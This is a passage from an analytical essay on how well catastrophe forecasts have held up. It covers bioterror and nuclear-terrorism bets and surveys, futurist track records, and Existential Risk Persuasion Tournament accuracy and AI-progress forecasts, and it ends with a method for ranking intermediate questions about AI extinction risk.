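Rees also made a prediction with a much nearer deadline than 2100. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, he predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Under the terms, casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, but not deaths the pathogen caused indirectly. Pinker took the other side in 2017, with a stake of $400 for charity.

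Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. He worried about "individual weirdos" with the outlook of people who write computer viruses, and expected governments to enforce rules on biotechnology about as well as they enforce drug laws. Pinker thought that people overrate disasters they can easily picture, and that pessimists look responsible whether or not they are right. The precedents had also killed few people. A cult had poisoned 751 people without killing any, anthrax sent by post had killed five, and a leak from a Soviet weapons programme had killed 66.

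The bet does not reveal Rees's probability. Long Bets requires both sides to stake the same amount at even odds and sends the winnings to charity, according to Gwern's essay *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. Someone betting for profit on those terms should think their chance of winning is above 50%, but Rees may have cared more about drawing attention to the danger. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article he wrote with Pinker, Rees described the bet as one "he fervently hoped to lose". Treating it as a 50% forecast would not help, because 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens.

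### A pandemic that did not settle the bet

By 27 April 2020 the writer Bob Ostertag had counted 211,533 deaths from Covid-19 and was asking whether the pandemic was a case of bioerror. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, puts the confirmed deaths at half a million or more by the end of June and another 1.4 million by December, which easily passed Rees's threshold.

In the first week of January 2021, the two men discussed by email how to settle the bet. Most experts thought the virus had passed to humans from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner, since the bet excluded natural pandemics. But neither man would rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so they agreed to wait for better evidence. By June they doubted they would ever be able to settle.

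According to Ridley, they agreed on a new test in 2022. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a lab leak was the more likely origin. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) called the original bet "too-vague-to-settle" and said they had adopted the criterion and deadline of a Metaculus question. He didn't name the question, but Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) fits Ridley's description and resolved as No.

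Pinker won on the terms he and Rees had agreed, although he thought the event he had bet against had probably happened. A few weeks earlier, he had told Ridley that he put the probability of a lab leak at 0.6, and he and Rees had long agreed that a lab origin would mean victory for Rees.

The new test measured what agencies were willing to state. Ridley found that none of the agencies on the list had taken a position. He thought the Chinese agency and the World Health Organization (WHO) never would, and Public Health England no longer existed. If a lab leak had only a 5% chance of leading two agencies to state in time that it caused the pandemic, the No result should have lowered Pinker's probability of a lab leak from 60% to about 59%.

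In January 2025, weeks after the deadline, Fortune (2025) reported that the CIA now favoured a lab leak, with low confidence. The CIA is not a public health agency, so its view would not have counted even if announced earlier. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin. But 23 members of a WHO advisory group wrote in a 2026 article, which UNMC (the University of Nebraska Medical Center) reproduces, that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, although they could not be certain without more data. In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* announced that superforecasters still favoured a natural origin, which settled a separate bet on whether two years of new evidence would turn them towards a lab leak.

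The event happened on the required scale, but nobody could resolve the original question because its wording also specified a cause. Many catastrophe forecasts also specify a cause. The XPT asked about engineered and natural pathogens separately, so if a pandemic killed more than 10% of humanity, people might not be able to tell which forecast it should count towards.

### Allison's two forecasts of nuclear terrorism

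Warnings about nuclear terrorism are easier to check because a nuclear explosion would be unmistakable. The best-known warning came from Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former US assistant secretary of defense. In *How to Stop Nuclear Terror*, Allison (2004) wrote that unless Washington changed course quickly, a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States would be "more likely than not in the decade ahead".

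Allison later described a broader event. In a 2008 Washington Times article, *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?*, he predicted the destruction of "one of the great cities of the world" by 2014 if governments stayed "on autopilot". In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) recalled that in his 2004 book he had meant a bomb anywhere in the world. An attack on Moscow would have fulfilled the later versions but not the first. Terrorists did not explode a nuclear bomb anywhere.

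"More likely than not" is too vague to score exactly, but Allison also made bets. He put up $51 against colleagues' $49 that an attack would happen before 31 December 2014. This implies a probability of 51% and a Brier score of 0.26. A colleague who privately thought the chance was 5% would have scored 0.0025.

Allison was happy to lose the money but still defends the estimate. He compares the decade to a single toss of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, and thinks it would take a lifetime of quiet decades to show statistically that he was wrong. Each quiet decade favours a forecast of 5% per decade over his 51% by 0.95/0.49, or about 1.9 to 1, so reaching 20 to 1 would indeed take five decades. But weaker evidence still counts, and the two decades that have now passed favour the lower figure by 3.8 to 1. A reader who began with even odds between the two forecasts should now give the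 lower one a 79% probability.

A better defence of Allison's forecast is that it assumed no significant new action to prevent an attack. Governments then killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders, removed all weapons-usable material from more than a dozen countries, and shut down or converted over 50 research reactors. These measures may have stopped an attack, but Allison's bets were not conditional on governments failing to act, so he lost them either way.

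The defence works less well for Allison's second forecast. In 2018, after listing these measures and new dangers such as North Korea's growing arsenal, he wrote that the chance of an attack somewhere in the world by the end of 2024 was "51 percent or higher". That deadline also passed without an attack. He had already allowed for everything governments had done by 2018, so only later measures could excuse the second miss. He admitted in the same article that he might "have slipped from analysis to advocacy".

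Some physicists and security experts gave numbers for the same danger. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras reviewed a sample of these estimates and found that they differed widely. Allison's colleague Matthew Bunn used a model to estimate a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism over ten years, which is about 3.4% a year and scores 0.08. Richard Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, told Congress in March 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year was 20%, though it could be 10%. One critic, who had co-written an article on terrorist bombs, replied on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) that 20% a year comes to nearly 90% over ten years, and suggested a figure about ten times lower.

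Garwin's number also illustrates a weakness in comparing Brier scores, which depend on how the forecast period is divided. A forecaster who says 20% every year for ten quiet years scores 0.04 on average, while one who states the same belief as a single 89% forecast for the decade scores 0.80. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because it is the same whether the years are scored separately or together. The 19 quiet years after Garwin's testimony favour a risk of 2% a year over 20% by about 47 to 1.

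### The Lugar survey

Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. Lugar (2005) printed the questions with the median and mean answers in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, so this is one of the few sets of expert warnings that anyone can score.

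| Attack somewhere in the world | Within 5 years: median (mean) | Within 10 years: median (mean) | Happened by 2015? | Brier score of 10-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) | No | 0.04 |
| Major biological terrorism with numerous deaths | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) | No | 0.04 |
| Major chemical terrorism with numerous deaths | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) | Probably not | 0.02 |
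| Dirty bomb affecting a large part of a city | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) | No | 0.16 |

The chemical question is the hardest to score. In 2007 insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs, but the explosions caused most of the deaths. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Most investigators blamed the Syrian government, but Lugar had asked about terrorists. If a lenient judge counted either case, the score for the ten-year median would rise from 0.02 to 0.72.

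The medians scored fairly well, but some respondents did not. Four put the probability of a nuclear attack within ten years at 100%, which gave them a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

Lugar also suggested a combined risk of "as high as 50%" over five years and 70% over ten, estimates that score 0.25 and 0.49. He warned against multiplying the separate answers because the risks were not independent, yet his figures are close to the 48% and 67% that this method gives for the medians.

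Lugar's experts did worst on a lesser-known question about how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and no other country has acquired nuclear weapons since. If North Korea counts as new, the five-year forecasts were reasonable, since most respondents had said one or two. But 60 of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question expected two or more, which was too high.

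By December 2009, one respondent was listing the survey's answers as "our pessimistic findings" in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes a later work that misreports the survey's 29.2% probability of a nuclear attack "somewhere in the world" as the probability of an attack on the United States. The error could have been expensive, because that work used the survey to discuss how much the country should spend on defence.

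### The 2008 commission

In December 2008, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress had set up, published *World at Risk*. The report predicted that unless "the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would "more likely than not" attack some part of the world with a weapon of mass destruction before 2014. The commission's *The Clock Is Ticking* repeats the full sentence, including the condition. The Cato Institute counted hundreds of news stories that led with the prediction, which it quoted without the condition.

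The Cato Institute also complained that in more than 100 pages, the commission never explained how it reached its conclusion, beyond mentioning conversations with experts. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) described the assessment as unanimous, but the Arms Control Association reported that commission member Henry Sokolski had criticised it.

The prediction may have come true. In *Statement of Senator Bob Graham*, the chairman defined the weapons as nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological. The Ghouta attack falls within the period but was probably not terrorism. In April 2013 a Mississippi man posted letters containing ricin, a biological toxin, to President Obama and two others. The letters killed nobody and were surely not what the commission had in mind, but its wording did not require any deaths.

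On the ordinary reading, the answer is no. "More likely than not" means anything above 50%, so the Brier score is worse than 0.25 by an unknown amount. Whether the condition was met is harder to judge, because the commission did not define decisive action. In its January 2010 report card, the commission gave the US government an F for its ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack, so it evidently did not think the world had done enough by then.

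### Grading the futurists

Catastrophe warnings with deadlines are rare, so some people have looked instead at the record of futurists, who made many more predictions about technology and society. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research graded old non-fiction predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did best and Heinlein worst. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who had commissioned the work, concluded that futurists' overall record seemed fine.

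Later that year, the programmer Dan Luu graded a wider group, including Ray Kurzweil, Alvin Toffler and Michio Kaku, and came to a much harsher conclusion. Luu found that most of the well-known futurists were usually wrong, and thought the grading of the three science-fiction writers had been too generous.

The two projects covered different people, which explains some of the disagreement, but the grading rules can matter just as much. A futurist might make 100 predictions, of which 30 are clearly right, 30 are clearly wrong and 40 are too vague to judge. A grader who leaves out the vague ones would get an accuracy of 50%, while one who counts them as failures would get 30%. If most informed people already expected 20 of the correct outcomes, a strict grader might give no credit for those either, and accuracy would fall to 10%.

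Each rule can be reasonable, depending on the purpose. Leaving out vague predictions measures how often a futurist's clear predictions were right, while counting vague ones as failures measures how useful the futurist would have been to someone who had to act on the predictions. But none of these percentages measures calibration, because the futurists rarely gave probabilities.

### How far the cases generalise

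Nearly all the weapons forecasts were too high, but they are less independent than they look. Allison, Bunn, Garwin and Lugar's experts were all forecasting nuclear attacks over roughly the same years, so their misses are close to a single result. The forecasters also influenced each other. Allison was one of Lugar's 85 respondents and a member of the 2008 commission, and he cited both Bunn's 29% and the survey's matching average to support his own warning.

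Since none of the predicted attacks clearly happened, someone who gave every danger 0% would have a perfect record. Forecasts with no positive cases cannot show whether anyone can tell real dangers from imaginary ones.

The survey is weak even as a test of exaggeration. If Lugar's four ten-year medians were accurate and the risks independent, there was a 33% chance that none of the attacks would happen. If every median was three times too high, the chance was 72%. A decade without any of the attacks therefore favours threefold exaggeration over accuracy by only about 2.2 to 1, and by less if the risks tend to rise and fall together. The forecasts of new nuclear states are better evidence that these experts were too pessimistic, although one successful treaty or policy could have made all 60 of them wrong.

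The warnings people remember are a biased sample. Allison's attracted attention because he was prominent and made bets, and because a failed prediction of disaster makes a good story. Many virologists warned before 2020 that a new respiratory virus would cause a pandemic, but most gave no date or probability, so their warnings cannot be scored as correct. A fairer test would score every dated warning published in some past year, with the year chosen before anyone checked the outcomes. Lugar's survey comes closest, because a large group answered fixed questions and the answers were published before the outcomes were known.

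None of this shows how to correct Rees's fifty-fifty estimate. Allison's record might justify discounting another of his forecasts, but Rees's estimate covers a different kind of event and a much longer period.

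## What short-term accuracy says about long-term odds

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, but a reader could trust the people who have done best on questions that have already resolved. The XPT's organisers wanted to test this approach, and they had asked the same people about both the next few years and the end of the century. They could therefore check whether the forecasters who were more accurate in the short term gave higher or lower odds of catastrophe.

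The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results in 2025, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By then 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. (The tournament had 59 questions, so the larger number presumably counts each end date separately.)

### Thirty-eight resolved questions

The resolved questions were about biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters did about as well as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant,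 or at about the 3rd percentile.

The two groups were much further apart on AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
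| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results were not independent, because all of them depended on how fast language models improved. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts, and counting them as a single trial gives about 3 to 1. The right figure is somewhere in between.

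The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

Different specialists answered the two sets of questions, so one possible explanation is that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field. That would have made the AI experts more accurate and the hydrogen and carbon capture experts less accurate. An overall score averages the two sets, so it is a poor guide to whose judgement to trust on either.

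Individual forecasters also failed to beat two rules that require no judgement. One is to predict no change, and the other is to extend the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

The no-change rule would be useless for estimating the odds of extinction, because it gives 0% to any disaster that has never happened.

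### A correlation near zero

The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their odds for 2100. For each long-term risk, the correlation between the two was close to 0, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. None of the correlations was statistically significant.

Either the superforecasters' 1% for extinction or the experts' 6% could still be a far better forecast than the other. But readers can't choose between them by adopting the view of the forecasters who were accurate on short-term questions, because those forecasters disagreed about the long-term odds.

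The comparison could also have missed a real relationship. With 169 people, chance will often produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a weak relationship would be hard to see. A score from 38 questions is a rough measure of skill, which makes the relationship look weaker. If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, the observed correlation would be half the true one (√0.25 = 0.5), so a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15.

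The participants were also unusually skilled. The superforecasters had qualified through their track records and most of the experts through their jobs, so the tournament included few poor forecasters for comparison. If skill varied half as much among participants as among people in general, a correlation of 0.3 in the general population would shrink to about 0.16 in the tournament. Luck would then halve it again, to about 0.08.

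The longest of these questions ran for about three years. Doing well on them requires keeping up with the news and knowing how fast things usually change, and it isn't obvious how much either helps with forecasts for 2100. The superforecasters' earlier records are little evidence of long-range skill either. Most of these forecasters earned the title in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, where most forecasts were for only one to six months ahead, according to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019).

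### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, looked for old forecasts of ten years or more to find out how accurate they had been. He concluded that they were hard to learn much from. Many were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others were precise but hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but researchers had to guess whether this was right because their sources had no figures for that year.

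Like the futurists, these forecasters had rarely given probabilities, so nobody could check their calibration. There was usually no simple rule to compare them with, so nobody could tell whether the questions had been easy. As far as Muehlhauser could find, nobody connected with the best-known studies had ever gone back to check them. He paid for a new study of long-range forecasts, but found its results difficult to learn from too.

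Tetlock had some better data, but it couldn't be scored yet. In 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to a larger project, he had asked small groups of specialists and other well-educated people for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. The last of these came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

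Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of 21 potential nuclear powers was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, and to back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible border changes and secessions. On the nuclear questions, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for non-specialists (lower is better). When specialists put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Specialists also beat a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, a rate nobody could have known in advance.

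This is better than many sceptics thought possible. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up on the same data, measures the 25-year forecasts another way, by pairing a country that declared itself a nuclear power with one that did not. Specialists gave the first country the higher probability about 97% of the time, and non-specialists about 89%.

On borders, though, specialists did no better than others, with a Brier score of 0.097 against 0.092. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, concludes that expertise "appears overrated" and suggests that nuclear proliferation may be technical enough to give specialists an advantage. If so, we can't assume that skill in one subject carries over to another, even when the two are this close.

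The evidence is also weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. Of the countries on the list, only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Participants spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, with instructions to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions.

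The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, and here the questions ran to a full century:

| Nuclear weapon used in combat within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have the better record so far on both proliferation and nuclear war, but their century odds are almost the same as everyone else's. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who has forecast well does not narrow the uncertainty about nuclear war by 2097. The XPT had the opposite problem, because its two groups had nearly equal records but very different odds.

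The averages imply that specialists expected more danger in the second 25 years than in the first. If no weapon had been used by 2022, the implied chance of one being used by 2047 was about 20% for specialists and about 15% for the others. The specialists may have had reasons to expect the increase, or the answer scale may have produced it. Someone who believed the ten-year risk was 4% had to answer zero, so the scale probably lowered the short-term answers of the least worried people most.

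The specialists' better record on nuclear war is also due in large part to the absence of a war. Their average Brier score over the first 25 years was 0.01, against 0.06 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, which would have reversed the ranking.

Participants' beliefs about nuclear deterrence predicted their odds of nuclear war within a hundred years much better than whether they were specialists. Those who thought deterrence was robust gave lower odds, with a correlation of −0.77, which accounts for about 59% of the variation in their answers. Twenty-five years without a nuclear war provides little evidence about which view of deterrence is right.

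### AI progress since the tournament

Results on the XPT's AI questions suggested that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, and later evidence mostly supports this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts from several groups, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

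In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people on the same forecasting panel expected. AI systems reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd gave such a breakthrough a 7% chance by the end of 2027. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year.

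Some recent forecasts of AI progress were close, while others were too fast. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same respondents were fairly close on most other tests, though they expected 62% on a cybersecurity test where the result was 82%. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, expected faster progress than occurred. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

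Superforecasters have since raised their odds of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, they and the AI experts both gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming it happens, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. That implies the superforecasters saw roughly a 40% chance by 2047, whereas those in the XPT had given AGI a 13% chance by 2070. The definitions and the people differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a large change.

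Even the new forecasts may underestimate how fast AI is improving. Panellists predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a new result had already reached 3.1 hours.

### Speed and danger

Suppose that AI can cause a catastrophe only after it becomes much more capable than it was in 2022. The century odds are then the product of two probabilities:

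P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI) × P(catastrophe | advanced AI)

Mathematics tests and revenue figures provide evidence about whether advanced AI will arrive this century, but very little about whether it would cause a catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives advanced AI a 20% chance of arriving this century and a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for a total of 0.4%. Another gives 80% and 50%, for a total of 40%. If rapid progress persuades the first forecaster to raise the 20% to 80%, that forecaster's total rises to only 1.6%. The two totals still differ by a factor of 25 because the forecasters disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

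Timing explains part of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts in the XPT. When the superforecasters assumed that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, their odds of extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled from 0.38%. Quadrupling gives about 1.5%, which is half the experts' 3%, and the experts' odds might also rise on the same assumption.

The institute's spring 2026 survey provides more evidence that the two questions are separate. The superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do, but are more optimistic about it. About 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with about 58% of the experts. Similarly, people in Tetlock's 1997 group who expected more countries to acquire nuclear weapons were hardly more likely to expect nuclear war, with correlations between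 −0.07 and 0.15.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters on how new AI capabilities would change the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

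Most participants expected that to happen after 2030. It happened by April 2025, within months of the survey and before the researchers had published the results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. By the experts' own reasoning, their estimate for 2028 should have been up to five times as high. Their error about the date doesn't show whether 1.5% was the right risk once the capability existed. They also thought precautions could greatly reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

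A second study on the same subject found forecasters making the opposite mistake. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, and randomly chose which could use AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it would complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, or about four and five people.

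AI exceeded forecasters' expectations on a written virology test but fell short of them in helping beginners in a laboratory. The laboratory result seems more relevant to an attack, but the trial used models from mid-2025, and so few beginners in either group succeeded that it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Superforecasters predicted the trial best, with a median of 16% for novices with AI, and virologists did worst, with a median of 40%. But accuracy on the trial was again little help in estimating the larger risk. The middle half of all forecasters put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. The overall median was 0.3%, and the median of the 15 most accurate on the trial was 0.18%. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their odds, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them.

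Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI earned them by predicting technical progress, often by extending straight lines on graphs. Their predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture have been much worse. Whether a dangerous technology causes a catastrophe depends largely on how governments and companies respond to it, so a good record on technical progress supports only part of the forecast.

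Slower progress can also mean more danger. Forecasters who expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture should now expect emissions to be harder to cut, which is a reason to raise their odds of severe climate damage.

### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions will extend the test from three years to about eight. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to track these:

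| Subject | Questions resolving by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI | Whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists; when the first publicly known advanced AI appears |
| AI and the economy | US spending on computer research and development; the share of US GDP from software and information services; labour force participation in rich countries |
| Climate | Global surface temperature; the cost of green hydrogen; carbon dioxide captured from the air; the share of electricity from sun and wind |
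| Pandemics | International health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths |
| Nuclear weapons | Use that causes significant casualties |

Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he says so, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in the experts' favour, but if he doesn't, it will be only about 1.09 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour. The pandemic question can't show which group was more accurate, because both expected about two such emergencies. Most forecasts of extinction and other extreme outcomes by 2030 were so low that a few more years without one will provide almost no evidence about who was right.

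As more questions resolve, the accuracy scores will also depend less on luck, so a correlation with views on 2100 might appear. If the best forecasters turn out to be the ones most worried about AI, the institute could recalculate the correlation without the questions about AI progress. If the correlation disappeared, those forecasters would have shown that they were right about the speed of AI progress, but their view of its danger would still be untested.

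## Earlier events that would raise or lower the century odds

A forecaster who gives odds for 2100 can also say what would change them. If the forecaster names an event that might happen within a few years, other people can check immediately whether the odds are consistent, and later whether the forecaster changes them as promised. A question about such an event is called an intermediate question.

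### Checking the arithmetic

Let *C* be the catastrophe and *E* the earlier event. Then

P(C) = P(E)P(C|E) + P(not E)P(C|not E)

Today's odds are therefore an average of the odds the forecaster would give after each answer, weighted by how likely each answer is.

Suppose a scientist puts the catastrophe at 10%, gives *E* a 30% chance, and would go up to 25% if it happened. Then

0.10 = 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × P(C|not E)

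which makes P(C|not E) about 3.6%. The scientist must come down to 3.6% if the deadline passes without the event. Someone who would go up to 25% after bad news but stay at 10% otherwise should already be saying 14.5%.

The formula also limits how far an event can raise the odds, because P(C|E) can never exceed P(C)/P(E), which is 33% in this example. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used a survey that prompted people to revise any answers that broke this limit.

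A likely event can't raise the century odds by much when it happens. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Anyone who agrees with that estimate can raise their century odds by a factor of at most 1.6 if the event happens. If it doesn't happen by then, they may have to lower their odds by a much larger factor.

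Public figures rarely say what would change their odds, so there are few such statements to check. The closest case comes from biosecurity, where experts put the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3% and said it would rise to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists, which it soon did. Parry and colleagues later asked a different panel about a slightly wider event, which included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage, and the median was still 0.3%. The fivefold rise had not appeared, but because the panels had different members, this doesn't show that any expert failed to update as they said they would.

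The second panel's median forecaster also said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Researchers who repeat the trial could ask the same people again to see whether their estimates change as they said they would.

### How much a question can tell

A good intermediate question would change the odds a lot and could plausibly go either way. To combine the two requirements, start with the forecaster's uncertainty about the catastrophe:

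H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is the logarithmic score that someone who believes the probability is *p* expects to get. The expected information from a question is the amount by which its answer should reduce this uncertainty, on average:

H(P(C)) − P(E)H(P(C|E)) − P(not E)H(P(C|not E))

Dividing by H(P(C)) gives a percentage. A question that could not change the forecast gets 0%, and one that would settle whether the catastrophe happens gets 100%.

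The scientist at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.325 now and expects 0.277 after learning about *E*, an expected reduction of about 15%. Learning about a more dramatic event, with a 1% chance of happening, that would move the scientist from 10% to 90% has an expected reduction of less than 6%, because the event will probably not happen and its absence would hardly change the forecast.

### Conditional trees

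According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition*, Peter Scoblic and Tetlock had already proposed looking for clusters of questions whose answers give early signs of which future is emerging. McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a way to find and rank such questions.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that seemed at least 10% likely and would change that probability. The answers form a conditional tree, a diagram whose branches show the odds of extinction if an event does or doesn't happen. The institute offered $1,000 to people whose interviews produced the most valuable questions.

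The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, which helped the researchers shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 experts answered a random selection. The superforecasters gave extinction from AI an average probability of 0.25%, and the experts gave it 17%.

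These were among the most informative events for one group or the other:

| Event | Deadline | Value to superforecasters | Value to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
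| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Spending on AI is high, but experts find alignment very difficult and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The second event ranked first in both groups among questions that resolve by 2030. The last event would make the experts more worried and the superforecasters, on average, less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that nobody had built highly capable AI.

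The ranking is uncertain because only four to six experts answered each question, and none of the differences between questions was statistically significant. The superforecasters' high value for the second event comes mainly from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the odds of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. By the formula above, this one unlikely event accounts for half of that person's extinction risk.

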